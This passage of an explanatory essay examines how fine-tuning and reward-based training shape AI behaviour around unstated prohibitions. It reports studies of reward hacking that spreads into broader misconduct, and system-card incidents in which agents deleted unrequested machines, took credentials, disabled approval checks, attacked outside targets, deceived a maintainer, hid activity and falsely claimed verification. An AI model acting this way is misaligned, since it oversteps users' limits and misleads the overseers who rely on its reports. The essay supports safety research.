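| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
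| Llama 3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

The incorrect attempts made little consistent difference in mathematics but gave an average advantage of 12 points on the general tests and about 4 points on two further tests, of planning and medical knowledge. When the training data instead came from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, incorrect attempts improved mathematics scores by an average of only 2 points over correct ones, and the two largest models did slightly better with correct attempts.

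Tian and colleagues suggest that incorrect attempts are more varied, so a model is less likely to memorise a few standard solutions. Models trained on incorrect attempts were less certain about the next token and used more words such as "maybe" and "wait". These models may have learned to consider more possibilities before answering.

It is less clear that the models learned from errors in reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro put 2,599 of the 3,660 incorrect mathematics attempts (71%) in a category called "Evaluation System". The name suggests that many of these attempts failed because of how the checker compared answers rather than because of bad reasoning. Incorrect attempts also tend to come from harder problems, and a model may learn more from those whether or not it solves them.

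This would help explain why Slinko and colleagues got the opposite result when they added unmarked failures to software-repair data. A failed attempt at a mathematics problem can contain a page of good reasoning and one wrong number at the end, whereas a failed repair may contain harmful edits that the model must avoid to score well. Tian and colleagues also found their largest gains outside the training subject, while Slinko and colleagues tested the same kind of task that they trained on. A transcript in which a clerk deletes the wrong file is more like the failed repair.

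Training on both correct and incorrect attempts can work better than training on only one kind. Tian and colleagues mixed the two and gave more weight to attempts on which the model was improving slowly. Compared with an unweighted mixture, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics average from 52.7 to 55.2 and its general average from 65.6 to 67.3. In another experiment, a model given weighted training and then reinforcement learning scored 76.5% on MMLU, while one given unweighted training and the same reinforcement learning scored 72.8%.

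### Filtering bad text or labelling it

Developers face a similar choice in pretraining, where much of the text is offensive or wrong. In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues compared several ways of handling such text when training small models. One was to filter it out. Another was to keep it but put a "good" or "bad" marker before each passage, and then start with the "good" marker when using the model. They found that marking the passages gave the best balance between avoiding bad output and keeping the model's other abilities.

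Labelling bad text, rather than filtering it out, lets the model learn facts and language from it and learn how it differs from good text. However, the label only helps if the model uses it. Roger (2023) notes in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* that a model too weak to use the label properly may reproduce material from the bad passages when generating good ones.

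Later experiments suggest that a label can work when the training data also include contrasting examples. In the bird-name experiment by Clarke and colleagues, such examples tied the old-fashioned style to one user's name, and a "bad" marker could work the same way. With enough contrasting good text, the model would produce bad text mainly after the marker, but anyone who supplied the marker could get the model to produce it. Filtering bad text out of the training data avoids that risk, as long as the filter catches it.

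### Warnings that taught the mistake

Programming guides often label insecure code with a written warning not to use it. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested whether a model learns from the warning or from the code. He fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on mixtures of clean code and different kinds of material about security flaws. He then asked it for programs that could plausibly contain such flaws.

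| Material in the training data | Outputs with flawed code |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Only secure code | 10.0% |
| Flawed code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Flawed code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Indirect mentions, such as in fiction or news | 23.3% |

The warnings barely helped, and every output from the model trained with them also included warning text. Next-word training should produce this result, because the data showed a warning followed by flawed code and the training rewarded the model for predicting both. Nothing in the loss penalised the model for reproducing code that followed a warning.

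The labels in the 2023 pretraining experiments marked good text as well as bad, and the developer used the "good" label to ask for good text. Enkhbayar's test requests had no such label.

His experiment was small. He doesn't report how many outputs he tested in each condition, but all six rates in the table are multiples of one thirtieth. If he tested 30, the difference between 83.3% and 76.7% would be two programs, so the warnings could have had a moderate benefit that the test missed. The rise from 16.7% to 76.7% is too large to be explained by the small sample. The evidence covers only one model of 3 billion parameters and one kind of content.

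Enkhbayar also argues that models represent describing a flaw and committing one in the same way. In a different model, Gemma-2-2B, he found an internal feature that was strongly active when the model wrote flawed code, with or without a warning, but only weakly active for secure code. Similar activity with and without the warning is unsurprising, because the model was writing flawed code both times. A better test would compare the feature's activity when the model writes flawed code with its activity when the model discusses that code in prose.

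Most of the prompts he tried as a remedy, including instructions to write secure code, had no effect. One prompt, which told the model that its training might be compromised, reduced the rate of flawed code to zero, but he considers it impractical because a developer would already need to know about the problem. Fine-tuning with the related internal features switched off also reduced the rate to zero.

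If the filing company wants to use a transcript of a bad deletion as a warning, it shouldn't train the assistant to reproduce the deletion. It could keep the mistake in the text but train only on what the clerk does next, such as restoring the file and telling the owner. Li, Qiang and colleagues did this in their software experiments. They kept the small model's mistakes in the record of the task but trained only on the large model's choices.

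### Text that training only made less likely

A low reward is a stronger signal than a warning because it directly makes the model less likely to produce the penalised text. But the model may have to store some information about that text to avoid it. Roger tested whether this information could appear in the model's output in another context.

He trained Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, on random passwords of 16 tokens, each drawn from 26 possibilities. Using DPO, he first trained it to prefer new random passwords to a fixed set of 2,560 whenever the prompt began with "regular". The model learned to give the passwords in the fixed set a very low probability. He then trained it to write out 95% of them when the prompt began with "reverse", while still penalising all of them after "regular". He never trained it to write out the remaining 5%.

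After "reverse", the model still gave the tokens of those remaining passwords about 13% more probability than chance (about 4.3% per token instead of 3.8%). It had evidently memorised something about the passwords from the penalties alone, and had partly learned that "reverse" meant using what it had memorised.

A whole password became about seven times as likely, but the chance of producing one was still practically zero. The 13% is the average peak over eight runs, and the effect faded as training continued. It appeared only in some models, and only when Roger kept half of the network fixed during the first round of DPO and used the two prompt words. The experiment shows that such a leak is possible, but it doesn't show that one is likely in ordinary training. That possibility is a reason for the company to use an invented password in a negative example instead of a real one.

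### Models that misread "should not"

Even a model that has never trained on a bad example may mishandle a prohibition in its prompt. In the main part of their study, Elkins and Chun put 14 moral dilemmas to 16 models. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and has a chance to rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with a statement such as "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". The statement for each dilemma had four wordings, and each model responded to each wording 30 times, which gave about 27,000 decisions.

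Four small open models (1 billion to 4 billion parameters) appeared to support the acts 24% of the time when the statement contained "should" and 77% when it contained "should not". The figure reached 100% with a more complicated wording, such as "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store". That wording also brings in the daughter's health, so it changes more than the negation.

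The audit counted disagreement with "He should not rob the store" as support for robbing it, so the 77% doesn't mean that the models recommended robbery 77% of the time. The small models mostly disagreed with both kinds of statement, agreeing with "should" statements about 24% of the time and "should not" statements about 23%. Their answers seem to reflect insensitivity to the word "not" more than approval of the acts.

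Human coding supports a more cautious reading. In the coded sample, the automatic count treated 102 responses as support, but 39 of them didn't support the act, and 25 of those 39 opposed it in their reasoning. Using the human codes, Elkins and Chun estimated support across all the models at 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not". The automatic count was least reliable for the small models, which often gave a decision and then argued for the opposite. The models also had to give their decision before any reasoning.

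Larger models were generally more consistent when the wording changed, though not completely consistent. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete reversal), OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.18 and the small models scored 0.64 to 0.86. Reasoning probably helps, since xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 0.20 with reasoning and 0.47 without it. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, scored 0.71.

The dilemmas ask models to judge what someone else should do, and Elkins and Chun point out that they didn't test whether models obey instructions. A model that misjudges "He should not rob the store" might still follow "Do not delete the duplicates". The filing company could test this by giving its assistant that instruction for one copy of the folder and "Delete the duplicates" for another, then counting the files left in each.

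## What reward-based training supplies and what it leaves unsaid

The company could also count the files left in each folder and use the count as a score, which reward-based training can use to change the model. The clerks don't have to demonstrate mistakes, because the assistant makes its own during training.

### How a score changes the model

Suppose the assistant makes n attempts at the same task. Attempt i is a piece of text yᵢ, which the model produces with probability π(yᵢ) and the grader gives a score rᵢ. The simplest form of the policy-gradient update changes the model's weights θ by

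Δθ = η × (1/n) × Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log π(yᵢ),

where r̄ is the average score and η sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇ log π(yᵢ) is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make attempt i more likely. The difference rᵢ − r̄, called the advantage, determines how far they move that way, or how far they move the opposite way if it is negative.

An attempt that scores above average has the same kind of effect as an example in supervised fine-tuning, while one that scores below average is a negative example. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split the training objective into one part for each kind of attempt. They note that common algorithms such as PPO and GRPO rescale the rewards so that they average zero. As the model improves, the average rises, and an attempt that would once have scored above it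 can fall below it.

If every attempt gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the scores don't change the model. A grader can therefore influence only choices that make some attempts score higher than others.

### What the grader does not check

Suppose the assistant tries ten times to tidy the full disk. In five attempts it sorts the files carefully, and three succeed. In the other five it deletes files first, and all five succeed. The grader gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the average score is 0.8. Subtracting this average gives each success an advantage of +0.2 and each failure an advantage of −0.8.

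| | Careful filing | Deleting first |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 5 | 5 |
| Successes | 3 | 5 |
| Average advantage if the grader scores only success | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Average advantage if any attempt that deletes scores 0 | +0.3 | −0.3 |

Training with the first grader makes deletion more likely because deletion happens to coincide with success, although nobody has rewarded deletion as such. With the second grader, the average score falls to 0.3 and training makes deletion less likely. If careful filing always succeeded under the first grader, which doesn't check for deletion, training would favour neither behaviour, and the assistant could go on deleting at whatever rate it started with.

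A small penalty may not be enough. If the company takes 0.3 off the score of any attempt that deletes files, a successful deletion scores 0.7, which is still more than the 0.6 that careful filing averages. The penalty has to exceed 0.4 before training favours careful filing on this task, and it would have to be larger on a harder task. Even scoring deletions 0 fails when careful filing never succeeds, because both methods then score 0 and training favours neither. A prohibition applies however useful the forbidden act would be, but a useful enough act can outweigh a penalty. To make the penalty work like a prohibition, the company would have to score a deletion lower than any failure.

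It would also have to define deletion broadly enough. A program that counts files would miss an assistant that frees up space by replacing thirty-nine scans with empty files with the same names.

### Scoring the result or the steps

Zhu and colleagues describe the usual method for mathematics and code, which gives every token of an attempt the same reward. If a twenty-step attempt that includes a deletion succeeds, all twenty steps become more likely, including the deletion. If an attempt fails because of a bad last step, the nineteen good steps before it also become less likely.

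Much of this unfairness averages out over many attempts. A useful step appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so the net push on it is positive. A harmful step that makes no difference to success gets a net push of about zero, so training does little to discourage it.

With rewards for steps, the update has a separate advantage for each one:

Δθ = η × (1/n) × Σᵢ Σₜ Aᵢₜ ∇ log π(yᵢₜ),

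where yᵢₜ is step t of attempt i, and its probability depends on the steps before it. The company could then give the deletion a negative score and the other nineteen steps positive ones. This teaches the distinction from fewer attempts, but somebody has to judge every step, and the model that Slinko and colleagues used for this missed most of the harmful ones. A step grader can also penalise an unfamiliar method that would have worked, whereas a grader that looks only at results leaves the model free to find it.

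For a prohibition as simple as the one on deletion, the choice between the two matters less than whether the grader has the relevant information. A program that compares the folder before and after the task scores only the result, but it can still detect a missing file. It can't tell whether the assistant read a confidential document during the task, because reading leaves the folder unchanged.

### The penalty for drifting

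Developers often add a second term that discourages the model from moving far from where it began. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's attempts, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The constant β sets the cost of drifting. If training could find the best possible solution, it would be

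π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

which has the same form as a Bayesian update. The starting model supplies the prior, and the reward takes the place of the evidence.

Two attempts that earn the same reward stay as likely relative to each other as they were before training. If the assistant originally archived duplicates nine times as often as it deleted them, and the grader scores both alike, the ideally trained model still archives them nine times as often. The penalty measures only how much the model has changed, so it can preserve a cautious habit without any rule against deletion, but it preserves careless habits just as well.

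It also gives way when the reward is large enough. Suppose the assistant chooses between careful filing, which succeeds 60% of the time by luck, and deleting first, which always succeeds. The assistant initially deletes first 1% of the time. In the ideal solution, this rises to 2.7% if β is 0.4 and about 36% if β is 0.1. If β is 0.02, it almost always deletes first.

A model can keep avoiding an action for a while even if training never penalises that action, because it seldom tries what it finds unlikely. If the assistant deletes with probability p, and deleting scores 0.4 more on average than not deleting, the expected push on the log-odds of deletion is proportional to p(1 − p) × 0.4. That push is about 25 times weaker at p = 1% than at p = 50%, and it is zero at p = 0. Geodesic, an AI safety group, uses a simplified model in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* to illustrate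 such "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the starting model strongly influences what training amplifies.

Reward-based training also seems to change the weights in simple ways. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in tests on eight models and seven algorithms, the largest component of the change recovers over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. A simple change can still alter behaviour in many situations, so the model's other habits may not survive.

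### Training on failures alone

Below-average attempts can be seen as negative examples, and Zhu and colleagues tested what such examples achieve by themselves. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. Some copies of the models learned only from correct attempts, some only from incorrect ones, and some from both. The researchers then measured how often at least one of k attempts at a new problem was correct.

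The copies that learned only from failures improved on the starting model at nearly every number of attempts. The failure-only copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B did about as well on a single attempt as copies that learned from both successes and failures, and it generally did better with 256 attempts. Learning only from successes improved results on the first attempt but made the attempts so similar that, with more than eight, the model did worse than before training.

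Zhu and colleagues trained and tested Qwen3-4B with its extended reasoning mode turned off. After training only on failures, it got 94.0% of the standard test problems right on the first attempt, close to the 94.5% it scores with that mode on. Training on both successes and failures gave 93.9%, while training only on successes brought no improvement.

The gradient explains where the correct answers come from. Suppose the assistant gives "archive" a probability of 0.6, "move" 0.3 and "delete" 0.1, and it happens to delete and gets a negative reward. The update lowers the score of "delete" in proportion to 0.9 (1 − 0.1) and raises the scores of "archive" and "move" in proportion to their existing probabilities, 0.6 and 0.3. Qwen's models had evidently learned a good deal of mathematics before this training, so suppressing their wrong answers left mostly right ones.

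Punishing deletion would work less well on an assistant that already favoured another harmful action. If it gives "overwrite" a probability of 0.5 and "archive" 0.1, punishing a deletion raises the score of "overwrite" five times as much as that of "archive". The company would then have to catch and punish an overwriting attempt as well. Zhu and colleagues conclude that negative rewards refine what a model knows and don't introduce entirely new behaviour. Their proposed method trains on both successful and failed attempts and gives the failures more weight.

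### Does it generalise better than imitation?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reward-based training on two tasks whose rules changed between training and test. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model had to find a route through city streets, using compass directions such as "northeast" in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. Both methods started from the same version of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which had already had some supervised fine-tuning.

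The table gives results under the changed rules, as the percentage of card games won and the percentage of correct steps on the routes.

| Task | Starting model | After reward-based training | After further supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Routes, described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Routes, shown as images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

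The training tasks were consistent with two rules, "use the value that the prompt gives for a king" and "a king is always 10". Both methods used these tasks, but only supervised fine-tuning pushed the model towards the second, narrower rule. Most of the difference between the methods comes from the harm that supervised fine-tuning did to the model's performance. Reward-based training added only three or four points in the card game, and on the text version of the route task the starting model was already right four times out of five. So reward-based training seems to have done well here largely because it preserved the model's existing ability to follow stated rules.

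Reward-based training also had some advantages in the comparison. A checking program flagged wrong answers so that the model could try again, and Chu and colleagues found that more rounds of checking improved generalisation. They also found that reward-based training still needed the initial supervised fine-tuning to make the format of the model's answers stable enough for the checker.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that there is a gap but proposes that it comes from the data and can be closed by filtering the examples used for imitation. It also cites earlier work in which small models that imitated a stronger model's answers reasoned as well as or better than models trained with rewards. The DAgger experiments support this emphasis on data, since small models improved when they learned from corrections in situations they had reached themselves. Part of the apparent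 benefit of rewards may therefore come from practice in situations the model reaches itself.

None of this shows which rule a model follows when nobody states one. Chu and colleagues tested whether a model follows a new instruction, but the filing assistant has no instruction about duplicates.

### When cheating spreads

An optimiser that exploits whatever its grader leaves unchecked can learn to pass a test without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding model can end the program with a success code before the tests run. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models which learned such tricks in the company's own training environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. This is another case of emergent misalignment, but here the models found the bad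 examples themselves and the grader rewarded them.

Anthropic's models and environments aren't public, so Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open ones in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families, with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, on programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. The models could use three tricks to pass the tests without a solution: ending the program early, making every comparison come out as equal, and rewriting the test report.

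The models learned about the tricks either from a prompt that described them and asked the model not to use them, or from earlier training on about 70,000 synthetic documents that discussed them. With the prompt, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. With the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The cheating did spread to other misbehaviour, but unevenly. One Olmo 7B model that had learned from documents framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 65% of trials of one test, and a second run with the same set-up did so in 39%. On three other tests, the first model misbehaved only 2.5% to 5.5% of the time. Golechha and colleagues compared each model with a copy that had the same training in environments where the tricks didn't work. Olmo 32B was significantly worse than its copy, but the result for Olmo 7B was less clear because its copy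 had also become slightly worse. When the researchers combined the prompt with the documents, GPT-OSS 120B misbehaved significantly less than before.

Unlike MacDiarmid and colleagues, they also found that the documents made two of the models worse even before any reward-based training. Some of the misconduct in the second set-up may therefore come from reading about cheating, much as Enkhbayar's model learned flawed code from warnings about it.

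The drift penalty had a previously unreported effect. With β at 0.02, Olmo 32B still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. Without the penalty, the trick appeared openly in its reasoning, and the model misbehaved more in the other tests. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model which cheats without reasoning about it has mostly memorised the trick, which leaves less to generalise. This complicates rewarding steps, because a grader that read only the reasoning would have approved many of these attempts.

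### Giving permission during training

One remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is allowed, or even to ask for it, and then to leave that instruction out when people use the model. If the grader can't detect a trick, the model will probably learn it anyway, but the instruction can change what else the model learns along with the trick.

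The reasoning resembles the earlier account of how a model settles on a character. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest character would use the trick 5% of the time when the prompt forbids it or doesn't mention it, and a dishonest one would use it 90% of the time. Each rewarded use then favours the dishonest character by 18 to 1. If the prompt allows the trick, the honest character might also use it 90% of the time, and a rewarded use favours neither. The model can then learn to cheat on the test without becoming more dishonest. Real training doesn't weigh two characters against each other this neatly.

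Kutasov and colleagues got better results when they put an instruction to be ruthless before examples of good behaviour. This could be because good behaviour counts for more when the prompt asks for the opposite, just as cheating counts for less when the prompt allows it.

How well the method works is unsettled. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites MacDiarmid and colleagues and two other papers from 2025 as evidence that it partly prevents the spread, and a 2026 paper by Dubiński and colleagues as evidence that it can still generalise badly. When Golechha and colleagues tried it, a reader commenting on their results noticed that the prompt asking the model to cheat had led to the highest average misconduct. That would contradict Anthropic's finding, but the reader pointed out that the error bars were wide and that nearly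 all the misconduct came from one test.

Part of any apparent success may also come from testing the model without the sentence that allowed cheating in training. The filing company could train its assistant in a practice folder with the words "you may delete anything here", so that deleting would count as following instructions. The company should then expect the assistant to delete freely whenever a user writes something similar about a real folder.

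*Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, from the safety research organisation Redwood Research, tentatively proposes a different way to control what else the model learns when it learns to cheat. Developers would give the model a harmless form of reward-seeking to fall back on, so that flawed rewards strengthen this motive instead of a more dangerous one, such as a desire for long-term power.

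### Learning to please the grader

A model that cheats may have learned one trick, or it may have learned to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the latter reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as a model that aims to do what the developer wants. More training with an accurate grader therefore can't separate the two.

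Their method changes what the model believes about the grader. They write thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. One copy of the model trains on these, and a second copy trains on documents with the preferences swapped. For a behaviour f, the measure is

rate of f when the grader prefers f and the developer doesn't − rate of f when the developer prefers f and the grader doesn't.

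A model scores zero if it ignores both preferences and above zero if it follows the grader's. The two authorities need to be opposed because a model that learned only of the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified who each version had been trained to please, although the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

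They then applied it to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points while the model was learning skills, before any safety training. Most of the tests concerned trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, while its preferences between the other authorities changed little. The growth was clear on some tests and doubtful on others.

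In another experiment, the model could not both be honest and finish its task, because it had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that the task required.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise: grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Broke its promise: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
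| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so documents about a grader that valued task completion changed little. Documents about a grader that valued honesty made it much more honest, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task finished. Results were similar in a test where the model could falsify reports to regulators. In another example, a user asked for a random odd number while a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the late checkpoint answered 4.

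Models trained to reward hack also showed more reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues compared two models that Redwood had trained to cheat on tests with the original versions, on one matter of coding style. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, which has public versions from before and after its reward-based training, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it. Højmark and colleagues also warn that their synthetic documents may favour one authority in a way they haven't noticed, though that wouldn't easily explain why the late checkpoint of o3 responded so much more than the early one.

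### Why some traits spread

Varied training might favour reward-seeking because it gives each task-specific trick fewer chances to be reinforced. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1,000 updates. If they all come from one kind of task, all 1,000 can reinforce both a trick that works only on that task and a general habit of working out what the grader checks. If the developer divides them equally among 100 kinds of task, only 10 updates can reinforce each trick, while all 1,000 can still reinforce the general habit.

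*Physics of RL* develops this idea in a toy model, where reward-seeking dominates by the end of training if the training is varied enough, however unlikely it was at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general, formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. They tested it on several models and training set-ups. Arguments about why traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative. Such measurements would let researchers test those arguments and help developers address the causes of misaligned traits.

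If the toy model is right, the usual advice to fix narrow generalisation with more varied data is incomplete. More variety makes it harder for the filing assistant to rely on a trick that works only with invoices. But it doesn't favour an assistant that cares about the files over one that has learned to work out what the company's checking program checks, since both would do well on every kind of task.

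Good traits can also spread. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI on realistic situations in areas such as health, science and education. They rewarded traits such as truthfulness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the areas used in training, and the gains persisted when testers tried to undermine them. Because the grader scored traits, the training could reward caution where no one had written a specific prohibition.

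These models could have learned to be careful, or to recognise the kind of situation in which graders reward care. Higher benchmark scores are consistent with both explanations, because a benchmark has a grader too. The method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 could help to distinguish them. Researchers would train two copies of one of these models on documents with opposite claims about whether the grader rewards caution, then check whether both copies still leave the client's files alone.

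## Deployed agents that take silence as permission

AI developers now publish some evidence of how their models treat actions that nobody has mentioned, mostly in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) attributes misconduct in coding partly to eagerness to finish the task and partly to the model's assumption that it may do anything its instructions don't clearly forbid. This assumption is essentially the liberty rule.

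OpenAI studied how its own staff used GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the family, as a coding agent. Comparing records of two models' ordinary use can mislead, because people may give the models different work. OpenAI therefore cut recorded sessions short and had both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue from the same point. Another model simulated the software tools' responses, using a copy of the original code and a record of earlier responses. An AI monitor then rated the severity of each continuation from 0 to 4, partly by reading the model's written reasoning.

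Most of the misconduct was minor, such as exaggerating how well a task had gone. Level 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or turning off monitoring. Level 4 applies only when the conduct is part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has not seen GPT-5.6 Sol reach it.

GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though both did so rarely. OpenAI saw a similar increase in real use inside the company. The simulation was fairly realistic. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 42% of the time, and it would choose a perfect simulation 50% of the time.

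In one real case, a user told GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (computers that exist only as software), numbered 1, 2 and 3. The model didn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It shut down the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected.

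The user had never told the model to leave machines 5, 6 and 7 alone, but most people would understand an instruction to delete three named machines as excluding the others. The adults in Stegall and colleagues' barn experiment mostly treated a list of permissions the same way.

OpenAI's other examples fit its explanation less well. In one, a user asked the model to keep a job running, and it searched hidden folders for saved login credentials and copied them to another machine. The request didn't mention credentials, so the model may have taken silence as permission. In another, the model wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it had not. No assumption about what the user had left unsaid would explain that dishonesty.

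### GPT-6 Astra and later Claude models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two months later, gives the same explanation, but the newer model did better on nearly every test of overreach. The table compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol. For the hacking test, OpenAI chose extremely hard problems and planted an easier route to an answer in a nearby system outside the assignment.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
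|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3 or above in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Coding tasks with a flag at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Retried or bypassed an action that a reviewing model had refused | 5% | 0% |
| Attacked the planted system in the hacking test | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused unwanted outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
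| The same, with written rules about when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Serious flags fell from about one in 740 coding tasks to one in 1,600. At the lower rate, a million similar tasks would still produce about 630 serious flags. In one flagged task, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read messages. In another, a user wanted an hourly helper to fix failing code checks, and Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off the requirement to approve each action. Astra was flagged for searching for credentials more often than Sol.

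A model may behave better because it detects signs that it is being tested. Apollo Research also tested Astra before its release, and at the highest reasoning setting the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

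That is a reasonable answer to the objection, but it covers only suspicions the model wrote down. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, which the monitor relies on. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misconduct that was harder to detect, though the most destructive actions would be obvious even without the model's reasoning.

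The improvement was largest in tests resembling a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and much smaller in ordinary coding. Critics suspect that OpenAI fixed particular failures without removing the underlying tendency. OpenAI replies that it built no training tasks to target the hacking test, although it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere in training.

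Anthropic has reported similar behaviour. In June 2026, it wrote that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. For the later Mythos 5.1, it found incidents involving disabled permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. In these incidents, the model tried to finish the user's task. The companies counted different things in different settings, so this figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 is safer than Astra.

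### When nobody stated a limit

An agent that overreaches is taking silence as permission only when nobody stated a limit. In other cases the limit was ambiguous, or it was clear and the agent exceeded it anyway. Several incidents during security testing in 2026 help to distinguish these cases.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and it turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people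 to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

AISI had not told the agents to keep their attacks off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. The institute explains that it had previously been unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions. The case looks like silence taken as permission, except that when someone publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It may have done so only because the attack depended on secrecy, but it had evidently worked out that the people involved would object.

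AISI later ran a controlled test of GPT-6 Astra, reported in OpenAI's system card for the model. The model faced hard hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

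This is the best evidence that silence matters, because only the stated scope changed, not the model or the challenge. Yet in a set of runs chosen as likely to produce overreach, Astra always reasoned about what was in scope. It often tried to ask the user for permission (81%) and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27%). It also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much that affected its actions.

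### When the limit was ambiguous

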